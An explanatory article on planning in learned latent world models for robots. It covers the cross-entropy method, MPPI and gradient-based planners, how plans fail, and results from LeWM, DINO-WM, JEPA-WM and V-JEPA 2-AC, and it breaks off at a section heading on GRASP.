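# Planning by gradient descent or sampling against learned costs in latent world models

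## What does it mean to plan against a learned cost in a latent world model?

Planning with a latent world model is a way for a robot or simulated agent to choose its actions. Neural networks first learn from recorded data to predict what each action leads to, using a compressed numerical description of the scene instead of pixels. Given a task, a search procedure then tries out sequences of actions inside the learned model. It assigns each sequence a cost based on how far the predicted outcome is from a goal, and sends the lowest-cost sequence to the robot. The goal is usually a picture of how the scene should look at the end.

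### The parts and the objective

An encoder is a network that turns an observation $o$, typically one camera image, into a latent state $z$: a vector or a grid of learned features. A predictor is a second network, which takes a latent state and an action and returns the latent state one step later. The two together make up a latent world model. To find out where a whole sequence of actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_H)$ leads, the planner encodes the current image once and then feeds the predictor its own output again and again:

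$$\hat z_1 = \mathrm{enc}(o_1), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

This is a rollout, and the number of steps $H$ is its horizon. The hat marks a predicted quantity. The rollout uses no real images after the first, so an error in the second step becomes part of the input to the third.

The planner compares the end of the rollout with the encoded goal image $o_g$ and looks for the actions that bring the two closest together:

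$$\hat C(a) = \lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_g \rVert^2, \quad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g), \qquad a^* = \arg\min_a \hat C(a).$$

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) both use this objective, apart from small differences in indexing. In *LeWorldModel*, a latent state consists of 192 numbers, so the predicted cost $\hat C$ is a sum of 192 squared differences. None of those numbers is designed to represent the position of the robot or of a door.

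Planners can minimize $\hat C$ by sampling or by gradient descent. Among the sampling methods, the cross-entropy method (CEM) samples action sequences, keeps the lowest-cost ones and refits its sampling distribution to them, while model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages the samples with weights that fall exponentially with cost. Because the predictor is differentiable, gradient-based planners can compute how $\hat C$ changes with each action and shift the actions in the direction that lowers it.

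A robot can execute only the first part of a plan, take a new image and plan again from there. Control engineers call this kind of replanning model-predictive control. Systems differ widely in how much of the plan they execute before replanning. Maes and colleagues group five consecutive actions into one step of the predictor and plan five such steps, so each plan covers 25 time steps of the simulator, and the robot executes all 25 before planning again. Other systems replan after every action.

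The designers train the predictor and either train the encoder or reuse a pretrained one. The search procedure is hand-written code with a few settings, and the weights of both networks stay fixed while it runs. The cost is a simple distance formula, also written by hand. It is still learned in the sense that it compares the outputs of a trained encoder, so training determines which scenes count as close. Some other systems go further and train a network to predict a reward or a value, which the planner then maximizes.

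The usual alternative is a policy, a network that maps an observation, and often a goal, directly to an action. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DINO-WM* that a policy has to contain the solution to every task by the time its training ends, whereas a planner can work out a solution when the task arrives. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two on simple navigation tasks in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. With plentiful, good data from one fixed layout of two rooms, their planner reached the goal in 79.6% of trials and the five policy-learning methods in 86% to 100%. On maze layouts absent from the training data, the planner still worked after training on as few as five layouts, while the policies failed. The planner could also switch tasks without retraining. When Sobal and colleagues flipped the sign of its cost, it fled from a pursuer instead of approaching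 a goal. However, evaluation with the planner took about 100 times as long as with the policies.

### From a position paper to working systems

The current line of work goes back to a 2022 position paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. As *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) summarizes it, a world model predicts what would follow from candidate actions, a cost module evaluates each predicted future, and a planner executes only the first step of the lowest-cost plan before planning again. LeCun also proposed a way to train such a model, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which the network learns to predict representations of observations without reconstructing pixels.

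That training method has a well-known weakness called collapse, in which the encoder can learn to map every image to the same vector. Prediction is then trivially perfect, but the representation is useless. A planner could not tell good actions from bad ones, because every outcome would be at distance zero from every goal. The systems below differ largely in how they avoid collapse.

Sobal and colleagues tested a planner called PLDM ("planning with a latent dynamics model"). Its encoder and predictor are trained together, with extra loss terms that keep the representations varied. Its cost differs from the standard objective only in summing the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, which favors plans that approach the goal early. PLDM searches with MPPI and replans at every step.

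DINO-WM, by Zhou and colleagues, avoids collapse by not training an encoder. It trains only a predictor on top of a frozen DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. DINOv2 gives a feature vector for each small patch of the image. Replacing these vectors with DINOv2's single summary vector for the whole image, which has less spatial detail, reduced success at pushing a block into place from 90% to 44%.

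LeWorldModel (LeWM), by Maes and colleagues, returns to training everything together. Its loss has just two terms, the prediction error and a regularizer that pushes the latent states towards a Gaussian distribution, which a collapsed encoder cannot produce. The model is small, with about 15 million parameters, and the paper reports planning up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM. LeWM did better than DINO-WM and PLDM on the block-pushing task but worse than both on the simplest task, navigating between two rooms.

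Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, coined the name JEPA-WM for the whole family, including PLDM and DINO-WM. They varied one component at a time (encoder, predictor, training loss, planner) and combined the best choices into a recipe, which the table lists as JEPA-WM. In the simpler simulations, the recipe also uses proprioception, the robot's own joint or position readings, and adds the distance between the encoded predicted and target readings to the cost with a weight of 0.1. For real-robot data and for Robocasa, a more realistic kitchen simulator, it uses only images.

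| System | Encoder | Training data | Cost | Default planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | learned jointly with the predictor | navigation trajectories without rewards, from purposeful to random | distance to goal, summed over all predicted steps | MPPI, replanning at every step |
| DINO-WM | frozen DINOv2, patch features | recorded trajectories for each task, mostly random; noisy expert replays for PushT | squared distance at the final step | CEM with replanning |
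| LeWM | learned jointly, one vector per image | 10,000 to 20,000 recorded episodes for each task | squared distance at the final step | CEM, whole plan executed before replanning |
| JEPA-WM | frozen DINOv2 in simple simulations, DINOv3 for realistic images | recorded simulator trajectories; the real-robot dataset DROID | L2 distance at the final step, plus proprioception in simple simulations | CEM |

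The four systems are easy to compare because they share datasets, but LeCun co-authored the papers behind all of them, so most of the evidence comes from one circle of collaborators.

### The test tasks

The same handful of simulated tasks recurs throughout this literature.

- Wall: an agent in one of two rooms must pass through the door in the dividing wall to a goal in the other room.
- TwoRoom: nearly the same task in a different implementation, with the agent drawn as a dot seen from above.
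- PointMaze: a ball with momentum, which the agent moves by applying forces, must reach a given spot in a maze.
- PushT: the agent pushes a T-shaped block on a flat surface into a target position and orientation.
- Cube: a robot arm in a three-dimensional scene picks up a cube and places it at a target.
- Reacher: an arm with two joints must match a target pose with the whole arm and not only with its tip.

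Success rates on these tasks are safer to compare within a paper than between papers, because test conditions differ. Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 50 pairs of start and goal in the Wall task, and it solved 96%. Terver and colleagues, who averaged over several stages of training, report 64.1% for DINO-WM on the same task and 78.8% for their own recipe. The distance to the goal and the number of steps allowed also vary. In TwoRoom, Maes and colleagues draw start and goal from the same recorded trajectory, 25 time steps apart, and allow 50 steps, while Sobal and colleagues place the goal at random in the other room and allow 200.

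### Three ways a plan can fail

A good model does not guarantee good plans. Terver and colleagues stress that even models which faithfully predict the results of many actions in a row do not automatically succeed at planning. To see what else can go wrong, two more quantities are needed beside the predicted cost $\hat C(a)$. The true cost $C(a)$ is the same distance, computed on what really happens: execute the plan, encode the final image $o_{H+1}$, and measure

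$$C(a) = \lVert \mathrm{enc}(o_{H+1}) - z_g \rVert^2.$$

$S(a)$ is 1 if the plan accomplishes the task the designer intended and 0 otherwise. The planner has access only to $\hat C$. $C$ is known only after the plan has run, and determining $S$ requires a check from outside the system, such as a simulator that tracks every object's position.

Suppose a robot is in the left-hand room of Wall, and the goal image shows it in the right-hand room, just behind the dividing wall. The only door is some way off to the side. The search returns a plan $\tilde a$, which need not be the best plan $a^*$, and the robot drives up to the wall and stops there. At least three different faults could cause this.

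The search may have failed to minimize the predicted cost. A route through the door exists, and the model would predict it correctly, but the search began with a plan that heads straight for the goal. Every small turn towards the door makes the predicted end point worse, and only a larger turn would make it better, so a search that takes only small downhill steps gets stuck. In this case, called search failure, $\hat C(\tilde a)$ is well above $\hat C(a^*)$. Terver and colleagues observed it on Wall, PointMaze and PushT, where gradient descent got stuck in local minima and did far worse than sampling.

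In the second case, the search finds a plan with low predicted cost, but the prediction is wrong, which is called model error. For example, if the training data contain few collisions, the model may predict that the robot passes straight through the wall. The predicted cost $\hat C(\tilde a)$ is then near zero, but the real robot ends up on the wrong side and the true cost $C(\tilde a)$ is high. A plan that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed is an adversarial plan. When the search settles on a plan because the model mispredicts its outcome, that is model exploitation. Agrawal and colleagues measure the discrepancy as $C - \hat C$, which they call the model-simulator gap. On 50 PointMaze trajectories that the model had not seen, gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost but not the true cost, so the gap widened during the search.

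The third possibility is that the search and the model are sound but the cost is wrong. From above, a robot just left of the wall looks almost the same as one just right of it. If the encoder gives them almost the same latent state, the plan that stops at the wall has a low predicted cost and a low true cost when executed, yet $S(\tilde a) = 0$. This is called cost error, or cost misspecification, because the cost ranks real outcomes differently from the task. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) raises this concern about object manipulation, where success depends on an object's position and orientation, and the distance between latent states may not reflect either.

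The first two faults add up in a simple way. For any plan that the search returns,

$$C(\tilde a) = \hat C(a^*) + \big[\hat C(\tilde a) - \hat C(a^*)\big] + \big[C(\tilde a) - \hat C(\tilde a)\big].$$

The first bracket is the shortfall of the search, and the second is the model's error on the chosen plan. The remaining term, $\hat C(a^*)$, is the lowest cost the model predicts for any plan within the horizon, and it can be large even when both brackets are zero. If $H$ is too short for the robot to get through the door and back along the wall, the lowest-cost plan is to drive up to the wall and wait. This again counts as cost error, because a robot in the doorway would be closer to finishing the task but farther from the goal by the planner's measure.

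The second bracket does not capture one kind of model error. If the predictor wrongly treats the door as blocked, the good plan gets a high cost and the search discards it, so nobody executes the plan and discovers the mistake. This kind of error may explain why PLDM's success rate fell from 79.6% to 34.4% when Sobal and colleagues trained it only on trajectories that stayed within one room. The predictor is the obvious candidate because it was never trained on a crossing, but a success rate measures only $S$ and cannot show whether the predictor was the cause.

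LeWM's weak performance on TwoRoom is just as hard to diagnose. Maes and colleagues trained simple read-out networks to recover the agent's position from the latent state, and these were as accurate as with PLDM, which plans better on this task. They conclude that the representation does not lack information and suspect the dynamics model or the planning procedure, which would mean model error or search failure. They also suggest that the Gaussian regularizer leaves the latent space poorly structured in such a simple environment. There could then also be cost error, because a read-out network can pick the position out of 192 numbers and ignore the others, whereas the squared distance weights them all equally.

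## How do sampling-based planners search for actions?

How the search works determines whether a poor result, such as LeWM's on TwoRoom, could be a search failure. CEM and MPPI both shift their sampling distribution towards action sequences with low predicted cost, but in different ways.

### The cross-entropy method

CEM keeps a Gaussian distribution over whole action sequences, with a mean and a variance for every number in the plan. Maes and colleagues describe the procedure in LeWM, which runs as follows:

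1. Set every mean to 0 and every variance to 1.
2. Draw $N$ action sequences from the distribution.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute its predicted cost.
4. Keep the $K$ sequences with the lowest cost, called the elites.
5. Refit the distribution, so that its new mean and variance are those of the elites:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} a^{(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{elites}} \big(a^{(i)} - \mu\big)^2.$$

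6. Go back to step 2. After a fixed number of iterations, return the mean as the plan.

The returned mean is usually a sequence that the planner has never rolled out. If half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight into it. Further iterations often fix this, because sequences near the middle get high costs and the elites eventually all pass on the same side. The pseudocode for LeWM allows the planner to return the best sequence it found instead of the mean.

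LeWM uses 300 samples and 30 elites, with up to 30 iterations on PushT and 10 on the other tasks. Maes and colleagues took this setup from DINO-WM. Because the predictor processes five actions at a time, rolling out a plan of 25 actions takes five predictor evaluations. On PushT, one plan therefore requires

$$30 \times 300 \times 5 = 45{,}000$$

predictor evaluations, and on the other tasks 15,000. The encoder runs only twice per plan. A graphics processor can evaluate all 300 sequences of an iteration in parallel, but the iterations have to run one after another.

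Planning time depends mostly on the size of the latent state. LeWM finishes a plan in under one second, while Zhou and colleagues measured 53 seconds for DINO-WM, even with a smaller search of 100 samples and 10 iterations. LeWM encodes an image with about 200 times fewer feature vectors than DINO-WM, so each evaluation takes much less computation. When Maes and colleagues gave both models the same amount of computation for planning, LeWM clearly outperformed DINO-WM on PushT and Cube, although DINO-WM is slightly better on Cube without that limit. Even DINO-WM is fast compared with some simulators. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with ropes and loose particles, the simulator needed about three seconds to advance by one step, so simulating just the first step of 1,000 sequences one at a time would take 50 minutes.

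### One update by hand

A one-dimensional example shows what a single iteration does. A robot stands at position 0 on a line, its goal is at position 2, and an action $a$ moves it by $a$. If the latent state is the robot's position and the model is perfect, the predicted cost is $\hat C(a) = (a-2)^2$.

Suppose the planner draws six actions from the initial Gaussian: −1.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7. Their costs are 10.24, 6.25, 3.61, 2.25, 1.21 and 0.09. With $K = 2$, the elites are 0.9 and 1.7. Their mean is 1.3 and their standard deviation is 0.4, so the planner draws the next six actions from a Gaussian centred on 1.3 that is less than half as wide as the first.

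None of the six actions reached the goal, but the next round is more likely to. About 1.1% of samples from the initial distribution fall within 0.1 of the goal, compared with about 4.4% after the update. However, if the distribution narrows faster than its mean approaches the goal, the search ends too early. Maes and colleagues point out that CEM is not guaranteed to find the global optimum when the cost has several local minima.

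### Weighting the samples with MPPI

CEM gives every elite the same weight and ignores all other samples. MPPI, in its basic form, uses all of them and weights each by its cost:

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\!\big(-(\hat C(a^{(i)}) - \hat C_{\min})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(-(\hat C(a^{(j)}) - \hat C_{\min})/\tau\big)}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)}.$$

Here $\hat C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost among the samples. Subtracting it prevents numerical problems without changing the weights. The temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall as the cost rises. If one sample's cost is $\tau$ higher than another's, its weight is smaller by a factor of $e$, about 2.7.

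For the six samples above, the weights are:

| Action | Predicted cost | CEM, 2 elites | MPPI, $\tau = 1$ | MPPI, $\tau = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| −1.2 | 10.24 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| **New mean** | | **1.30** | **1.39** | **0.53** |

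At $\tau = 1$, MPPI moves the mean slightly further than CEM does, because the best sample counts three times as much as the second best. At $\tau = 10$, the weights are nearly equal and the mean barely moves towards the goal. At $\tau = 0.1$, the best sample gets almost all the weight and the new mean is 1.70, so the search depends on a single draw.

The right temperature depends on the scale of the cost. Multiplying all costs by ten has the same effect on MPPI as dividing $\tau$ by ten. CEM uses only the ranking, so it would pick the same elites. This difference matters for latent costs, whose scale changes with the encoder and with the number of features in the sum.

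Many implementations combine CEM and MPPI. In *Policy-Guided World Model Planning for Language-Conditioned Visual Navigation*, Chahe and Zhou (2026) select elites as in CEM, weight them as in MPPI, and refit both the mean and the variance with those weights. Their formula uses an inverse temperature of 0.8, which corresponds to $\tau = 1.25$. At a very high temperature, all elites would get the same weight, so the update would be identical to CEM's. At the end, their planner returns one elite, drawn at random with probabilities equal to the weights, instead of the mean.

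### Strengths and limits of sampling

Both updates need only each sample's cost, not its gradient, so the planner can work with a non-differentiable simulator or a cost that jumps when two objects touch. It also needs no memory for backpropagating through the rollout.

Sampling can avoid getting stuck in small local minima. Suppose a flaw in the model puts a narrow dent in the cost around the action 0.1, so that the predicted cost there is 3.0 instead of 3.61. A method that follows the slope downhill could get stuck in the dent. CEM still ranks this action fourth out of six, so the elites and the new mean don't change. MPPI at $\tau = 1$ shifts its mean only from 1.39 to 1.37. This protection fails if the dent is deep enough to change which samples rank best. If the predicted cost at 0.1 fell below 1.21, this action would replace 0.9 among the elites and lower CEM's mean from 1.3 to 0.9.

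The main weakness of these planners is that they become less effective as the number of dimensions grows. An agent that moves on a plane needs two numbers per action, so a plan of 25 actions has 50 numbers. As a rough model, suppose that the cost falls linearly and equally with all $n$ numbers of the plan, and that the planner keeps the best 10% of its samples, the elites. On average, the elites then lie about 1.75 standard deviations from the old mean in the direction of falling cost. This shift is spread over all $n$ numbers, so each one moves by only $1.75/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, which is 1.75 for a plan of one number but 0.25 for a plan of 50. Averaging over only 30 elites also moves each number at random by about $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$ standard deviations. Beyond roughly 90 numbers, this random movement is typically larger than the movement towards lower cost.

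More samples reduce the noise, and more iterations give the search more chances to improve, but both take time. A longer horizon makes planning harder because the plan contains more numbers to choose and each rollout takes longer.

One remedy is to start the search from a policy's proposals. Chahe and Zhou take four proposals from Octo, a policy pretrained on robot data and fine-tuned for navigation. They start the search from the mean and spread of these proposals and run only four iterations of 32 samples. In a test on recorded robot journeys, with features from a video encoder, the final position was on average 2.88 m from the recorded one, compared with 3.29 m for a search that started from zero and 3.02 m for Octo without planning.

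The iterative search contributed little to this gain. Scoring Octo's four proposals with the world model and taking the best, without iterating, gave 2.87 m. The comparison may also understate how well the search that started from zero could do, because Chahe and Zhou capped its standard deviation at 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. With that cap, it cannot get far from its starting point in four iterations.

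### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented test of this kind of search on physical robots. Its system, V-JEPA 2-AC, uses images from a single camera to control a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper.

They trained it in two stages. First, they trained an encoder with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the representations of masked parts of the videos. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a dataset in which people steer such arms by remote control. The videos include failed attempts and have no rewards or task labels. For each frame, the predictor also receives seven numbers that give the gripper's pose and whether it is open or closed. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame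 to the next, a quarter of a second later.

The cost is the L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between the predicted features and those of a goal image. A latent state has 16 × 16 positions with 1,408 features each, so the sum has about 360,000 terms, compared with 192 in LeWM.

Assran and colleagues minimize this cost with CEM, using 800 samples, 10 elites and 10 iterations. Each plan is a single action, which the robot executes before planning again. The search therefore covers only seven numbers, far fewer than for a LeWM plan, and largely avoids the difficulty of searching in many dimensions. The planner also limits each action to a movement of about 13 cm, because larger movements are rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them would be less reliable.

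A horizon of one action works only if each action that brings the scene closer to the goal image is also a step towards finishing the task. This fails for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere if the planner has only an image of the final scene. The first useful move would be to take the gripper to the object, which might not make the scene look any more like the goal. Assran and colleagues therefore supply three images, showing the gripper holding the object, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner works towards them for 4, 10 and 4 actions respectively, switching automatically. Whoever chooses the images has already broken the task into steps, so the search only has to find the movements between them.

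Assran and colleagues tested the system in two labs that do not appear in Droid, with ten trials per task in each lab. They collected no training data there. They compared the system with Octo and Cosmos, both of which they fine-tuned on Droid. They trained Octo to imitate the recorded actions, and used Cosmos, a model that generates video, as a world model with CEM and a latent goal cost. The table gives the success rates.

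| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | 60% | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
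| Pick and place a box | 10% | 65% | 50% | 0% |

The advantage over Octo is large on most tasks that involve objects, but the individual figures are imprecise. A success rate of 80% in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate between about 56% and 94%. The rates for different tasks are also hard to compare. Placing the box succeeded more often than grasping it, even though placing it requires a grasp.

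Grasping requires precise actions. The usual way to pick up the cup is to put one finger inside it and close the gripper on the rim, so a small error makes the robot miss. The robot can grip the box in more places, but its fingers have to be open wide enough.

V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to plan each action, and Cosmos took four minutes. For the 18 actions of a pick-and-place trial, that is about five minutes of planning with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. Cosmos also evaluated only 80 samples per iteration, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC, so V-JEPA 2-AC was about 150 times as fast per candidate action. With 800 samples, Cosmos would have needed about 40 minutes per action. Its smaller search may partly explain its failures, which makes the success rates harder to interpret.

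Assran and colleagues also plotted the predicted cost of different horizontal movements in one reaching task. The cost surface was smooth with a single valley, which makes it easy for CEM to minimize. However, the minimum was at a movement of about 5 cm, but reaching the goal image took a movement of 10 cm in the same direction. An error like this slows the robot down but does not stop it, because the robot replans after every action. In all three reaching tasks they plotted, the arm came within 4 cm of the goal.

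Errors in direction are more serious, and they depend on the camera's position. The model receives no information about that position, so it has to infer from the image which way an action will move the arm, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked, then used it for all experiments. To measure the effect, they placed the camera at various angles around the table, had the arm make 200 random movements at each angle, and searched for the action that, according to the model, would best lead from one frame to the next. The inferred actions were rotated relative to the real ones, by an angle that changed almost linearly with the camera's position. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm.

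This error comes from the model, so a more thorough search would not remove it. Because the error is systematic, Assran and colleagues suggest that a robot could calibrate itself by making some random movements, estimating the rotation from them, and correcting all later actions for it. They did not do this in their experiments.

They report two further limits. Prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts while the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the horizon, so tasks like pick-and-place remain difficult without intermediate images. The goal must also be an image, although people using robots outside a lab would often find it more natural to describe it in words.

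Later work has improved on the model but kept the search method. Terver and colleagues report that their recipe outperforms V-JEPA 2-AC on manipulation in experiments with simulators and real-world robot data. Their recipe for real-world manipulation differs from V-JEPA 2-AC in its image encoder, its L2 cost, and its use of six-step instead of two-step rollouts to train the predictor. They preferred CEM to two gradient-based optimizers and to the untuned default method of NeverGrad, a library of gradient-free optimizers.

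## How do gradient-based planners search, and when do they do worse?

A gradient-based planner starts from one candidate plan and improves it in small steps. At each step, it rolls the plan out in the world model and shifts all the numbers in it at once, against the gradient of the predicted cost:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a \hat C(a).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far each update moves the plan. Agrawal and colleagues start from random actions and repeat the update for a fixed number of iterations.

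In the one-dimensional example above, the predicted cost is $(a-2)^2$ and its gradient at $a = 0$ is −4. With $\eta = 0.25$, the plan moves from 0 to 1, then to 1.5 and 1.75, halving its distance from the goal each time. CEM used six rollouts to move its mean to 1.3, whereas each gradient step takes one rollout and one backward pass. This advantage should grow with the length of the plan, because one backward pass computes the gradient for every number in the plan.

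Gradient-based planning is older than today's world models. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) cites 1990 work by Sebastian Thrun and two co-authors as an early example. Mikael Henaff, William Whitney and Yann LeCun adapted the approach to discrete actions in 2017, and Universal Planning Networks, by Aravind Srinivas and colleagues, used it with learned image representations in 2018. From 2020, several groups combined CEM with gradient steps. Jyothir SV and colleagues returned to gradient-based planning with world models in 2023 and ran into local minima. Local minima and the size of the gradients are the two problems that still limit the method.

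### Exploding and vanishing gradients

An early action affects the final state only through all the later steps of the rollout. Let $A_s$ be the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) of the predictor's output at step $s$ with respect to the latent state it receives, and let $B_t$ be the Jacobian with respect to the action at step $t$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat C}{\partial a_t} = 2\,(\hat z_{H+1} - z_g)^\top A_H A_{H-1} \cdots A_{t+1} B_t.$$

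For the last action, this product contains no $A$ at all. For the first, it contains $H-1$ of them.

Suppose the latent state is a single number, every $B$ is 1, and 50 steps follow the first action. If every $A$ is 1.2, a small change to the first action moves the final state $1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100$ times as far as the same change to the last action. If every $A$ is 0.8, it moves the final state only $0.8^{50} \approx 0.000014$ times as far, so the first action receives almost no signal. A real latent state has many directions, and the predictor may stretch some and shrink others. If it multiplies one direction by 1.2 and another by 0.8 at each step, the first action's effects along the two directions differ by a factor of about 640 million after 50 steps.

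No single step size suits such a problem. In the example with 1.2, the curvature of the cost with respect to the first action is $2 \times 1.2^{100}$, or about 166 million. Gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so $\eta$ must stay below about $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$, and steps that small hardly change the last action.

Psenka and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If the model stretches some direction by a factor $\lambda > 1$ at every step and actions can influence that direction, the largest curvature grows at least in proportion to $\lambda^{2(H-1)}$.

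The same factors do little harm over short rollouts, because $1.2^5$ is about 2.5 and $0.8^5$ is about 0.33. Planners can also use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that divides each number's gradient by its recent typical size. This makes the step sizes more even, but it does not help a search that has already settled in a poor local minimum.

### Paths that first lead away from the goal

In the Wall example above, a search that takes small steps gets stuck even with a perfect model. To calculate how high the cost barrier is, suppose the dividing wall runs along the line $x = 0$, with the robot at $(-2, 0)$, the goal at $(1, 0)$ and the door at $(0, 3)$. For simplicity, let the cost be the squared distance between the robot's final position and the goal.

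| Final position | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 9 |
| Against the wall, opposite the goal | 1 |
| In the doorway | 10 |
| Goal | 0 |

Gradient descent has to pass through plans that end in the doorway, where the cost is 10, to get from plans that end in the left-hand room to plans that end in the right-hand one. Instead, it reaches the wall, where the cost is 1, and stops there. CEM does not have to pass through these high-cost plans. If just one sampled plan goes through the door and ends near the goal, it can join the elites and pull the distribution towards it.

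PushT has the same structure. To push the block left, the agent must first get to the block's right side, which may require moving away from where the agent should end up. Psenka and colleagues plotted the distance to the goal along a successful trajectory and found that it rises before it falls. PushT can also have flat regions. When the agent isn't touching the block, small changes to the agent's path don't move the block, so the gradient contains no information about how to push it.

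Including the intermediate states in the cost, as Agrawal and colleagues do for gradient-based planning, only partly helps. It gives early actions a more direct signal, because fewer Jacobians lie between an action and the states just after it, but it also raises the cost of every detour.

### Four optimizers on eight tasks

Terver and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of planners for this family of models. They tested CEM, NeverGrad, Adam and plain gradient descent on the same world models and latent cost. NeverGrad's automatic selection always chose a variant of CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that, like CEM, samples plans from an adaptive Gaussian. CEM and NeverGrad each evaluated 300 plans per iteration. The gradient planners took 500 steps by default and added a little random noise to the actions after each step.

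Two of the tasks come from Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In Reach, the arm moves to a target position, and in Reach-Wall it has to get around a wall on the way. For the real-robot data from DROID, Terver and colleagues compared the plans with the recorded actions, without executing them, and converted the error into a score between 0 and 80. All other figures in the table are success rates in percent, using the L2 cost.

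| Task | Replanning | DINO-WM: CEM | DINO-WM: NeverGrad | DINO-WM: Adam | DINO-WM: gradient descent | JEPA-WM: CEM | JEPA-WM: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | no | 81.6 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 14.5 | 83.9 | 17.7 |
| Wall | no | 64.1 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 78.8 | 1.1 |
| PushT | no | 66.0 | 47.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 | 70.2 | 9.1 |
| Metaworld Reach | yes | 44.8 | 28.1 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
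| Metaworld Reach-Wall | yes | 35.1 | 27.9 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| Robocasa Reach | yes | 19.1 | 25.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Robocasa Place | yes | 21.7 | 27.1 | 21.5 | 21.9 | 30.7 | 10.5 |
| DROID (score) | no | 39.4 | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 0.0 |

Terver and colleagues attribute the pattern to the shape of the cost surface. They argue that on Metaworld the surface is fairly smooth and the arm can reach the goal by always moving closer. PointMaze, Wall and PushT require detours, so gradient descent gets stuck. On DROID, manipulating real objects produces a cost surface with several separate minima.

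The recorded failures on Wall support the second part of this explanation. In one, the agent drives into the dividing wall and never finds the door, as in the example above. In another, an agent that starts near the edge of the image moves to the edge and stays there. Distance in the room would not create a cost minimum at the edge unless the goal lay in that direction, so the minimum probably comes from the encoder or the predictor.

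Local minima are also a more likely cause here than exploding gradients. On these three tasks, the planner unrolls the predictor for only six steps, so at most five Jacobians separate an action from the final state. If badly scaled gradients were the main problem, Adam should have helped, but its results are almost identical to those of plain gradient descent.

The gradient planners also explored very little. After each step, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. Even if this noise accumulated freely over 500 steps, it would shift each number in the plan by only about 0.07. CEM, by comparison, starts by sampling plans with a standard deviation of 1.

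The explanation for Metaworld is less convincing. In Reach-Wall, an obstacle can block the direct route, yet gradient descent beat CEM there when both used DINO-WM. The planner also replans after every 15 actions on Metaworld, while on PointMaze, Wall and PushT it executes a single plan of 30 actions. Replanning gives a search that got stuck another chance from a new position, so it may account for part of the difference. The advantage of gradient descent on Metaworld disappeared with Terver and colleagues' own model, where CEM was slightly ahead on both tasks. But the Metaworld results vary by 8 to 10 percentage points between stages of training, so that small lead is little evidence that CEM is better.

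On Robocasa, gradient descent with DINO-WM matched CEM at placing objects but reached the target in only 2.9% of trials, compared with 19.1% for CEM. Terver and colleagues describe the gradient planners' performance on Robocasa as reasonable, which fits only the placing task.

The zeros on DROID also need caution, because the score is zero whenever the average error is 0.1 or more, whether the plan was nearly right or useless. Terver and colleagues did not rescale the actions on DROID, and CEM limited the actions' size to 0.1. By default, the gradient planners used a step size of 1 and could start from actions with a standard deviation of 1. If they kept these settings on DROID, the search may have started far outside the range of sensible actions. CEM's settings for PointMaze, Wall and PushT, by contrast, came from a careful grid search. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against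 these gradient planners, which did badly on most tasks, than against gradient-based planning in general.

### GRASP: making the intermediate states free variables

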